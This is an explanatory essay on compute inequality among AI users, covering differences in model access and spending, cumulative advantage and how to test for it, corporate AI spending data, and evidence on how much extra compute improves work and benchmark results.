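# Compute inequality among users of AI, and whether the advantage compounds

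## What is compute inequality, and what would make an advantage compound?

Compute inequality is the difference among users of artificial intelligence (AI) in which models they can use and how much computing power they can afford to run them. It became a concern in 2025 and 2026, as AI systems that could do long assignments unsupervised came into ordinary use and the heaviest users began to spend thousands of dollars a month on them. The concern is partly that the difference may be unfair at any given moment, and partly that people who start with more compute may use it to get ahead, then use that lead to get further ahead.

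Suppose two market analysts have the same training, experience and kind of clients, and each has a week to compare forty companies. One uses a free chatbot, pasting in a few pages at a time and asking questions until she reaches the provider's daily limit. The other has $2,000 a month to spend on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. He starts forty agents on Monday morning, one per company, and spends the rest of the week checking their results.

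They differ mostly in how many tokens they use. Tokens are the units of text, about three-quarters of a word each, that AI models read and write and that providers bill for. A 3,000-word report is about 4,000 tokens. If each of the forty companies has published 15,000 relevant words, reading everything once takes about 800,000 tokens. Agents seldom process the text only once, because the model usually has to reread the record of its work so far at each step. A thirty-step job can therefore use many times more tokens than the documents contain.

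Every token takes some inference compute, the computing power used to run a model. Users mostly buy it through a subscription, which charges a flat monthly fee and limits use, or through metered billing, which charges for each token and lets them continue for about as long as they can pay. On a free plan, the provider pays for the compute and keeps the cost down with tight limits and often a weaker model. Training compute is the far larger amount of computing power that a developer uses once, to build the model. Neither analyst buys training compute, but it matters to them because it determines which frontier models (the most capable at a given time) are available to rent, and from whom.

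### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) gives the most developed account of how users' access can differ. It uses the term "agentic inequality" for the disparities in power and outcomes that may follow from unequal access to agents and from differences in the agents' quality and number. The idea is narrower than compute inequality because it leaves out ordinary chatbots, but broader because it includes obstacles that a larger compute budget can't remove.

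Availability, the most basic of the three dimensions, is whether a person can use even one agent. Somebody has to offer the agent, the law has to permit it, and the infrastructure to run it has to exist. The person must also be able to afford it, understand it and use it in a language they speak. Access to a model is not enough, because an agent also needs software that connects the model to tools and keeps a long task on course. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, but running the model still takes hardware and engineering skill. Some people who could use agents prefer not to.

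Quality covers an agent's core intelligence, its speed, its reliability, its ability to use tools, and its disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality. Falling prices may make an intelligent model available to everyone while access to the databases and software it needs to act remains restricted. Since more capable models typically cost more per token, a bigger budget buys better agents as well as more of them.

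Quantity is the number of agents a user can run at once. Several modest agents can outperform a single better one, particularly if they differ in their models, tools or assigned roles. Copies of the same agent tend to produce overlapping work, though, and the returns to adding more can fall sharply. The analyst with forty companies can easily use forty agents because his job splits into forty parts, but if he gave forty identical agents the same hard judgement, they might all return the same answer.

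Older digital divides were about devices and connections. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, compares unequal access to AI with the decades that rural Americans waited for electricity and with the millions who still lack good broadband. Tom Wheeler also borrows the language of the digital divide in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*. Researchers on the digital divide found long ago that a connection does not guarantee effective use, and the same is true of an AI subscription. The comparison is weaker for agents. A household with a laptop and a decent connection had crossed most of the old divide, and a second laptop added little, but there is no natural point at which more agents stop helping. Sharp and colleagues liken running many agents to directing a workforce, whereas an earlier technology gave its owner a better tool.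 They add that agents may bargain, bid and plan against one another for their users, so that the weaker agent's owner loses directly.

Frazier imagines a restaurant owner in Texas whose landlord, insurer and largest competitor all use AI against her interests, while her own free chatbot times out after five exchanges. The example is not evidence of how often this happens. The owner has a smartphone and an internet connection, so she would count as served by the standards of the older digital divide.

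The contrast with earlier technologies is easy to exaggerate. Wealthy people and firms have always been able to hire more lawyers and staff, and societies tolerate much of that advantage. Sharp and colleagues also acknowledge that a "good-enough" tier may suffice for most purposes where the gains from better agents taper off. Much of the argument about inequality therefore depends on how steeply results improve with extra compute, which is an empirical question.

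### Four claims about a gap

Even if the analyst with the budget does earn more, that difference will compound only if several other claims are also true, and each needs its own kind of data. People who worry about compute inequality often infer from the difference in earnings that it will compound.

1. **A level gap exists.** At one moment, users with more compute get better results than similar users with less. A single round of data can establish this, provided that the users really are similar. Handing out access at random is the surest way to make them so.

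2. **The gap persists.** Here researchers have to follow the same people. Two surveys a year apart may both find heavy users ahead of light users, but if different people were the heavy users each time, nobody has held a lasting advantage.

3. **The gap widens.** This takes repeated measurement, on a scale that leaves room for widening. If two users' scores on a test go from 70 and 90 per cent to 95 and 99, the gap has shrunk from twenty points to four. Yet the weaker user used to make three times as many errors as the stronger one and now makes five times as many. Money has a different trap: if incomes of $50,000 and $60,000 both rise by a tenth, the gap grows by $1,000 while the ratio stays where it was.

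4. **The gap widens because of itself.** Today's advantage produces part of tomorrow's. Measuring the gap more often or more precisely will not show this. It takes evidence about causes, and in particular about what later happens to people who got their early advantage by luck.

Only the last of these is a compounding advantage, and a gap can widen without one. Suppose developers improved their premium models every year and left the free ones unchanged. The gap between the two analysts would grow even if neither carried anything over from one year to the next, but equal access would close it immediately. If the advantage compounded, equal access might come too late to close the gap.

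Sharp and colleagues propose indicators including how many people use agents at each income level, how far free and premium agents differ on standard tests, and how agents of different strength fare against each other in controlled contests. These would be useful, mostly for showing whether a level gap exists. Tracked for long enough, they could also show the gap widening, but not what causes it to widen.

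### Cumulative advantage

The classic sociological source on self-reinforcing gaps is Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for a piece of work and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given".

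Misplaced credit can lead to a growing gap because recognition brings laboratories, money and students, which help a scientist produce more work worth recognising. Merton called the general principle cumulative advantage, in which "the rich get richer at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". As evidence, he noted that six American universities trained 22 per cent of the country's doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 per cent of those who later won a Nobel prize. He also noted that prestige draws the most promising students, so the figure reflects both whom the universities admitted and what they did for them.

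Twenty years later Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, asked why inequality in science was not far greater. Harvard, Columbia and the Rockefeller had accounted for only about a third of American laureates, despite their advantages. He suggested, without systematic evidence, that other forces limit the advantage: talented junior scientists leave departments crowded with eminent senior ones, poorer universities put all their money into a few fields, and governments deliberately spread their grants around. His figures are consistent with this. Ten institutions received 38 per cent of federal support in 1962, and ten universities received 28 per cent of federal research money in 1981. The two figures may not cover quite the same funds, but they show no runaway concentration.

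"Cumulative advantage" has since acquired more than one meaning, and the sociologists Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich set out to separate them in 2006. In the strict sense, "a favorable relative position becomes a resource that produces further relative gains" (quoted in Bask and Bask, 2015, *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*), and the current level of accumulation directly causes later levels. In the looser sense, members of a favoured group receive a steady benefit each year, and the benefits add up. *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment* makes much the same distinction, between a higher rate of return on larger initial resources and a longer time spent in favourable conditions. Real cases can involve both. Pfeffer and Goldrick-Rab found that American students' paths through college depended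 strongly on their earlier choices, and that an unfavourable early choice harmed disadvantaged students more than others.

Suppose a premium plan puts one analyst $10,000 ahead of the other in its first year. If the benefit is steady, the lead stays at $10,000 a year. If the benefit compounds, the first year's lead brings in better clients, and each year's lead is 1.2 times the previous year's.

| Year | Steady benefit: lead that year | Steady benefit: total so far | Self-feeding: lead that year | Self-feeding: total so far |
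|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $22,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $20,700 | $74,400 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $51,600 | $259,600 |

The gap in the analysts' savings would widen whether the benefit was steady or self-feeding. A researcher could distinguish the two using annual earnings, but not quickly, because the difference in the second year is $2,000, which ordinary changes in income could hide. A cleaner test is to take the plan away after one year. The lead in annual earnings would then drop to zero if the benefit was steady, but keep growing if it was self-feeding, because the clients would stay.

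Many cases fall between these extremes. Suppose the plan adds $10,000 every year and half of each year's lead carries over into the next. The lead then grows from $10,000 to $15,000 to $17,500, and eventually levels off just below $20,000. Today's advantage produces part of tomorrow's, but the gap widens by less each year. For it to widen by more each year, each dollar of lead has to produce more than a dollar of lead the year after, through earnings reinvested in compute or in some other way.

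Growth can compound without making people less equal. If two analysts' incomes both grow by a fifth each year, both are compounding, but the ratio between them stays the same. Bask and Bask cite an earlier model by Paul Allison and colleagues in which inequality rises only when some people accumulate at a faster rate than others.

### Why selection can look like compounding

Selection is the possibility that heavy users do better because of who they already were. Their compute budgets were not assigned at random. Employers may give the most compute to their best people, and those who buy their own are likely to be keener, better paid or more at home with the technology. Selection is therefore a rival explanation for a level gap. There is also a proof that it can reproduce a whole history that looks like success breeding success.

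*Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2023) starts with two versions of a two-period case. In the first, each person has a fixed talent T, and each result is talent plus new luck: Y₁ = T + X₁ and Y₂ = T + X₂, where T, X₁ and X₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first result has no effect on the second. In the second version, there is no talent. The first result is pure luck, Y₁ = √2·X₁, and the second is half of the first plus new luck, Y₂ = ½Y₁ + √1.5·X₂, so early success causes later success. In both versions, each result has mean 0 and variance 2, and the covariance between the results is 1. Because these values fully determine a joint normal distribution, both versions produce data with the same distribution, and no statistical test can tell them apart, however many people it covers.

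More generally, Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that every model built on fixed talent and luck produces the same records as some model in which only luck and past results matter. The reverse also holds, as long as the effect of talent may change over time. That condition fits AI well. In one of their examples, each success raises the rate of further successes, and the equivalent model is a population with fixed talents whose effect grows exponentially with calendar time. Similarly, if people differed in their skill at directing agents, and better models multiplied the value of that skill each year, the skilled would pull away faster and faster even if nobody's skill changed. Their records could look as if early successes had caused later ones.

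Their demonstration with real data used MusicLab, an online experiment in which people listened to 48 unfamiliar songs and downloaded the ones they liked. In one condition, nobody could see what others had chosen, so a song's popularity could not lead to more downloads. A model in which every download makes a song more likely to get the next one still fitted the results extremely well, and only the experiment's design shows that the model is wrong.

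Researchers can still choose between such twins by adding assumptions, but the conclusion then depends on those assumptions, which others may reject. Disputes arise even in basketball, which has abundant statistics on every player. Critics have reanalysed Biegert, Kühhirt and Van Lancker's finding that past honours sway All-Star elections, and the three still defend it in *There Is Cumulative Status Bias and Status Entrenchment in NBA Awards* (2026).

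According to Gelastopoulos and colleagues, the better solution is to find advantages that people received by chance, or nearly so, and track what follows. Experiments assign the advantage at random, while a regression discontinuity compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it. For AI, an employer could use a lottery to assign large agent budgets among staff who had all asked for one, then give everyone the same budget a year later. If the winners' lead kept growing after that, their head start would be the most likely reason.

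## How unequal is access to AI compute today?

Company spending is the best-documented part of compute inequality. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, can see what tens of thousands of businesses buy from AI providers and publishes monthly figures as the Ramp AI Index. In June 2026, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put AI spending at $7,449 per employee per month in the top 1 per cent of firms, $611 in the top 10 per cent and $11.38 at the median firm. The median amount would buy a $20 monthly subscription for just over half the staff.

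Ramp (2026) ranks firms by spending per employee and reports the median within each top group, so half of the top 1 per cent spend more than the published figure. The ranking leaves out firms that pay nothing for AI, which made up 44 per cent of Ramp's customers in September. If Ramp counted them as spending zero, the median firm would be among the lowest-spending of the firms that do pay. Ramp's data also omit the free tools and personal accounts that some employees use for work.

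The top group's spending has risen since June, with a fall in August:

| 2026 | Top 1%, first published | Top 1%, later revision | Top 10% | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June release | $7,449 | – | $611 | $11.38 |
| July | $7,401 | $9,873 | about $650 | $12 |
| August | $7,205 | $8,568 | $740 | $14.74 |
| September | $9,568 | – | $813 | $15.70 |
| October | $10,200 | – | $801 | $16.32 |

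Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) first put the August fall at 9.7 per cent, from $7,976 to $7,205, and warned that the estimate for such a small group is volatile and may be revised. Late transactions changed it considerably. TechInformed had reported July's figure as $7,401, but by November it was $9,873, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). That revision made the August fall 13 per cent. Spending then recovered, and October's figure, which Ramp's lead economist published in November in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), is the highest so far.

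Ramp offered several explanations for the August figures: engineers were on holiday, OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their prices, and some businesses had made cheaper models the default for all their staff. If lower prices were the main cause, the heaviest spenders may have used as much compute as before, or more. Among businesses that let Ramp track their tokens, volume rose 37 per cent in the four weeks to late October, while spending on them rose only 9 per cent. Spending is therefore a poor guide to how a firm's compute use changes from one season to the next, though it is more useful for comparing firms in the same month.

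Between June and October the difference between the top 1 per cent and the median grew from about $7,400 to about $10,200 per employee, but the ratio fell from roughly 655 to 625. I would not read much into the change in the ratio, because July's figure rose by a third after it was first published. We also can't tell from the published medians whether the same firms were at the top each month, or therefore whether any firm has kept a lead.

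Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of businesses produce 80 per cent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading suppliers, and that these businesses are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In June, the trading firm Citadel Securities similarly described a "bifurcation" between frontier AI at a few tech-heavy firms and the everyday AI that the rest of the economy uses (Fortune, 2026). Heavy spending is becoming less rare, though. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to the prospectus it filed in October for its stock-market listing, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026).

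### Do the top spenders equip their workers?

Ramp acknowledges that its customers are more "tech-forward" than most businesses, and Ramp (2025) called this "a fair criticism" of its adoption figures. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that 50.4 per cent of its customers paid for AI, while the government estimated that 18.9 per cent of all American businesses used it. Part of the difference comes from method, since the Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI and Ramp looks at what they buy. Paid adoption also varied within Ramp's sample, from 80 per cent in the information sector to 33 per cent in hotels and restaurants in September. The top 1 per cent of Ramp's paying customers, fewer than 500 firms, probably corresponds to a much smaller percentage of businesses in the whole economy.

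A harder problem is that Ramp divides a firm's AI spending by its number of employees, even when people outside the firm use the AI. For example, a five-person start-up might pay $50,000 a month for the model behind an AI research tool it sells to law firms. It would appear in the index at $10,000 per employee, although lawyers at other firms use most of the tokens. According to TechInformed, Ramp counts subscriptions and coding agents, but also tokens bought through an API (which lets software call a model directly) and rented AI chips. A company would buy the last two to put AI inside a product.

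The number of tokens involved makes resale a serious possibility. In late October, businesses in Ramp's token data paid OpenAI and Anthropic an average of $0.56 per million tokens. At that price, a firm spending $10,200 per employee each month entirely on tokens would get about 18 billion tokens per employee. Both agents that reread their own records and products with thousands of customers can use very large numbers of tokens.

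Spending by department doesn't show whether companies are buying AI for their employees to use or to run their products and services. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending Ramp could classify in October, but an engineering bill might cover the developers' own coding agents, the models inside the company's product, or both. The share from customer service and support had grown from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Kharazian suggests that this may reflect chatbots that answer customers, in which case the spending doesn't give any particular employee a better tool.

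*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours. This is some evidence against SaaStr's picture of a few hundred companies running agents around the clock. It is weaker evidence against resale, because a product sold to other businesses would also be busiest from Monday to Friday.

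Anthropic's prospectus has figures for individual users, which come closer to what workers actually receive. SaaStr reports that people on Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, spent under $75 a month on average if they did not use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The top 5 per cent of those who did use it spent roughly twenty times as much, or up to about $1,500. This compares the heaviest spenders in one group with the average of another, so it exaggerates the difference between typical users. The figures also cover only one supplier, while Ramp's heaviest spenders buy from several. Still, $1,500 is about a seventh of what the top 1 per cent of firms spend per employee. A twentyfold gap between workers is therefore much better supported than a 600-fold one.

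### A survey with a smaller gap

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior executives in March 2026 what their firms had spent on AI in 2025 and expected to spend in 2026. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, report that more than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee over the year, while the top tenth expected at least $2,800. That is a 14-fold gap. Converting the survey's annual amounts to monthly ones shows where it departs from Ramp:

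| Per employee per month | Ramp, June 2026 | Atlanta Fed survey, expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.38 | at most $17 |
| Top tenth | $611 (middle of the group) | $233 (bottom of the group) |
| Ratio | 54 | 14 |

The two sources give similar figures for the median firm and differ almost entirely at the top. Some of that difference arises because the survey gives the minimum spending in the top tenth of firms, whereas Ramp gives the median for that tenth, which is bound to be higher. Ramp's sample also contains more start-ups and technical firms.

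The survey question was also broader, since executives were told to include hardware, worker training and IT support as well as software and subscriptions. A firm that ran a training day and bought no tokens would count as spending on AI, which narrows the measured gap without giving any firm more compute. Timing may also matter, because the executives were forecasting in March and the top of Ramp's distribution grew by 14 per cent in one month that spring.

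A few firms in the survey appear to expect far higher AI spending per employee than the rest. Barrero and colleagues report average expected spending of $2,068 per employee for 2026, after capping the highest answers at the 99th percentile. Without the cap the average is $3,108, so about a third of it comes from the amounts by which the highest answers exceed the cap. Sectors differ less than firms do. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee, and manufacturers nearly $900.

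### Free users, subscribers and employees

Most individual users pay nothing for AI. According to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI has more than 50 million paying subscribers, or about 6 per cent of that number. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that most generative AI tools remain free or nearly free, and estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid for it.

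Free users' access depends on a provider's reasons for serving them. 极客公园 reports that Anthropic books the compute free users consume under sales and marketing, and that customers billed by usage brought in about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to favour business customers running agents when compute is scarce, and the outlet argues that it does.

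InterCapital lists Claude Pro at $20 a month and Claude Max at $100 to $200. Anthropic (2026), in its March report on Claude usage, says that paid accounts have access to all its model classes. Upgrading from the free plan to Pro therefore buys better models as well as more use, while upgrading from Pro to the top Max plan mostly buys more use. This tenfold price range is narrow compared with the differences between firms, and people who need more than the top plan allows have to use metered billing.

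Limits also affect which model people choose. In February 2026, paying users chose Opus, then the most capable class of model generally available, for 55 per cent of computing and mathematical tasks and 45 per cent of educational ones. Anthropic suggests that some users switch to a cheaper model to avoid reaching their limits, and that students may be especially careful. But the cheaper model may already handle most educational tasks well, in which case students lose little by using it.

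For employees, the employer's budget can matter more than any of these prices. A developer at one of Ramp's top firms may have thousands of dollars of compute a month, paid for by her employer, while an equally skilled developer elsewhere has a basic subscription. Even generous employers have begun to set limits. *Ramp AI Index显示最积极采用AI的公司每月每位员工花费7500美元* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes companies that used up a year's AI budget early or received token bills several times larger than planned. It also reports that industry talk has shifted from using as much AI as possible to limiting its cost. The company-wide defaults that Ramp heard about in August have a similar effect, since they steer staff to cheaper models whatever the total budget.

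The budgets are now large enough to compare with wages. In June, Ramp noted that the top 1 per cent of firms spent less than half of an engineer's typical monthly salary per employee on AI. 虎嗅网 puts that salary at about $16,000, which would make October's $10,200 per employee nearly two-thirds of it. If most of the money equips workers, a token budget is a substantial part of what such an employer offers a recruit. Unlike a salary, though, it can't be saved or spent on rent, and workers lose it when they change jobs.

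Light and heavy users differ in what they use AI for, as well as in what they can pay. Axios reports that nearly half of American adults use chatbots, most commonly to look up information. Many of them would have little use for a $200 plan until they found tasks that needed it.

### Countries and American states

Anthropic's March report also divides each country's Claude use by its working-age population, then calculates the leading countries' share of the total. The top 20 had 48 per cent in February 2026, up from 45 per cent earlier. Within the United States, by contrast, the top five states' share fell from 30 per cent in August 2025 to 24 per cent in February 2026. Equal use would give them about 10 per cent. The convergence has slowed, however, and Anthropic now expects states to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, rather than the two to five it previously estimated.

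These differences in use reflect more than access. Claude is more popular in high-income countries and in American states with more knowledge workers. Residents of every state can buy the same subscription, so the differences between states probably reflect people's jobs more than what they can afford. Income is more likely to explain the differences between countries, because $20 a month is a far larger share of a typical wage in a poor country than in a rich one.

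National averages also hide large differences among residents. Anthropic finds that people in poorer countries sometimes use Claude for more complex work than people in richer ones, because the few who use it there tend to be early adopters with technical jobs. The report is also based on samples of conversations with one company's models. A few people running agents could use most of a region's tokens without having most of its conversations, so compute may be more concentrated than these figures suggest.

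### Gaps that money cannot close

Some differences in access exist because a developer or a government decides who may use a model, and those left out can't buy access. OpenAI's Sol, for example, began as a preview for trusted partners and selected organisations before its wider release, according to Axios. Anthropic has restricted Mythos, which is related to its Fable model but more powerful, to a small number of trusted organisations. Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* in October that Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon for cyberdefence, with access for everyone else to follow.

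Each extra dollar buys a little more compute, but access to some models also requires the developer's permission, which need not depend on wealth. A company spending $10,000 a month per employee has no more access to Mythos than a student on a free plan, unless Anthropic has approved it. In practice, wealth and permission probably go together, because large and well-connected organisations are the most likely to become trusted partners.

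A government can also cut off access to a model for everyone at once. Axios reports that Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026 under American export controls. Customers who had built their work around it lost access however much they paid, which presumably narrowed the gap between them and everyone else for those weeks.

The effect of restricted access depends heavily on how long the restriction lasts. A preview of a few weeks gives selected partners a short head start, whereas an organisation with Mythos keeps its advantage until Anthropic widens access or a rival releases an equally good model. Developers' own staff have the most exclusive access. They can use a model before its release, and may be the only people who ever use it if it is never released. Rike and Buchanan report that OpenAI cancelled a release of its Astra model over security problems. This kind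 of advantage doesn't appear in spending data such as Ramp's, because developers don't buy access to their own models.

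## How much better are the results that more compute buys?

A bigger budget can buy a better model, or more tokens from the same model. Economists have tested better models by randomly assigning them to professionals. But the evidence on extra tokens comes mostly from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that AI models attempt on their own.

### Better models

The earliest direct test dates from 2024, before agents were in common use. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text without AI, then five more either without AI or with one of thirteen models, assigned at random. They earned a flat fee, plus $2 for every translation that experienced graders scored at least 6 out of 7.

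In one experiment, translators were randomly assigned models that differed widely in training compute. With each tenfold increase in compute, they took 12.3 per cent less time and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Their earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and grades, rose by 16.1 per cent, or about 19 cents on an average of $1.18. Slower translators saved the most time. Because of the random assignment, the gains can't be due to better translators choosing models with more compute. But training compute may not account for all of the gains, since the models with more compute may also have been newer and better designed.

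A year later, Merali (2025) tried to separate the two in a second paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, again with one of thirteen models or none. The tasks took 26 minutes on average, and each year of progress in the models cut the time by about 8 per cent.

Merali attributed about 4.8 percentage points of that 8.3-point annual gain to compute, because a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6 per cent less time and the training compute of new models was growing roughly sixfold a year. The other 3.5 points covered better algorithms and everything else. The paper gives the split as 56 per cent compute and 44 per cent algorithms, although its rounded figures give 58 and 42. Either split is rough, because the compute estimate has a p-value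 of about 0.31, which means that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong nearly a third of the time.

Users choose between models rather than between compute and algorithms, so the annual figure matters more to them. At 8 per cent a year, someone whose model is a year behind needs about 9 per cent longer for the same task, and someone two years behind needs 18 per cent longer. By comparison, workers with one of the thirteen models earned 81 per cent more base pay per minute than workers with none, and 146 per cent more once bonuses were included. For half-hour office tasks in 2025, then, most of the benefit came from having any model at all, and that model could have been a free one.

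Better models did not improve the finished work on the analytical tasks either. Merali also graded answers that the models produced alone on these tasks. Ten times the training compute raised those grades by half a point, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People working with the same models averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. This cost them money, since a grade of 5 earned a $15 bonus that most of the best models' unedited answers would presumably have won. Merali concludes that users limit what the models can deliver. That can't be true of all work, since the translators' grades did rise with compute, but it suggests that some people who pay for a better model will finish sooner without producing better work.

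### Why agentic tasks gained less, and what has changed

Merali called a task agentic if it took several steps with outside tools, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it, or extracting figures from several PDFs of more than 100 pages and running statistical tests on them. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on non-agentic tasks but by only $0.34 on agentic ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A year of model progress cut the time taken by 10.7 per cent on non-agentic tasks and 4.8 per cent on agentic ones.

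Participants used a text chat window with limited access to tools, not an agent. A better model could explain how to build the timeline, but the worker still had to build it. If 20 minutes of a 30-minute task go on steps the chatbot can't perform, a model that halves the remaining 10 minutes saves only a sixth of the total. Merali acknowledges that the design may underestimate what AI could do on agentic tasks.

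Models have since improved enormously at acting over many steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent on it. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the organisation that runs the benchmark, also shows how far smaller models lag:

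| Model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of short visual puzzles. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, is less than 10 points behind Fable on ARC-AGI-1, but 95 points behind on the games. Someone comparing the two models on short questions might see little reason to pay for Fable, but someone who needs an agent would see a strong reason to.

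Part of that gap may come from the harness, the software that feeds a model its observations and carries out its actions. GPT-5.6 did so badly in July partly because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own method of retaining context. Merali's chat window similarly limited the models. The estimate of $0.34 a minute is therefore out of date, but game scores don't measure how many minutes a manager with a modern agent would save.

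### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use more tokens on a task is to try it again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |
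| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

How much a larger budget helps depends on how hard the task is and how much the other user can already afford. On the easy task in the top row, a user with ten attempts is only 10 points ahead of a user with one. When each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, the lead is 69 points, but a hundred attempts add only 11 more. When the chance is 1 per cent, ten attempts usually all fail, and a user with a hundred is 54 points ahead of a user with ten. On even harder tasks, the overall chance of success is close to the number of attempts times the chance per attempt, so ten times the money buys nearly ten times the chance.

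All this assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. A programmer can run tests on code, and a mathematician can use Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. A consultant with ten forecasts of next year's sales has no such check. If each forecast has a 20 per cent chance of being right, one picked at random still has a 20 per cent chance. Users can check some work by hand, but then their time becomes the main constraint.

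Models don't reliably pick the best of their own attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let frontier models submit many answers to the same question and credited the best. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

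Attempts are seldom fully independent, because copies of the same model tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each problem in half of a set on any attempt, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 10 per cent, from which the formula would predict that it solves 65 per cent of the set within ten attempts. It would actually solve about 45 per cent, and more attempts could never raise that above 50 per cent.

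Repeated attempts can also help more than independent ones if the model learns from its failures. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had agents play new text games with hidden rules for five or ten rounds. Between the early and late rounds, the model Kimi K3 improved by 0.3 points with no memory of earlier rounds, and by 16.9 points when its prompt included complete records of them. Those records use tokens too, so here a larger budget let the model learn from earlier rounds as well as play more of them.

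### Coding agents that spend more and achieve no more

Several studies of coding agents seem to show that extra tokens are wasted. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used thirty times as many tokens as another on the same problem. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

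*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 500 broader programming tasks, such as updating a whole codebase after a package it depends on has changed. Across the combinations of model and harness tested, scores rose at first as token use increased, then flattened or declined.

Neither result shows what would happen if a user raised an agent's budget, because the researchers did not assign some runs more tokens than others. An agent that misunderstood the problem at the start would probably have used more tokens because it was failing. This is the same selection problem, but among runs instead of people. Bai and colleagues remove differences in difficulty by comparing runs on the same problem, but a run that began badly still differs from one that began well. The *BeyondSWE* comparison is looser because its points represent different models, and a weak model that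 takes many unproductive steps can lower the results at the high-compute end of the curve.

The four runs may also be worth more together than separately, because a developer with good tests could pay for all of them and keep one that passed.

However, Bai and colleagues found clear signs of waste. All eight models failed on the same 100 problems, and they generally used more tokens on those than on the 230 they all solved. Kimi-K2 used about two million more per problem, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Agents evidently can't reliably detect when they can't solve a problem, so a user without a spending cap may pay the most for tasks that fail.

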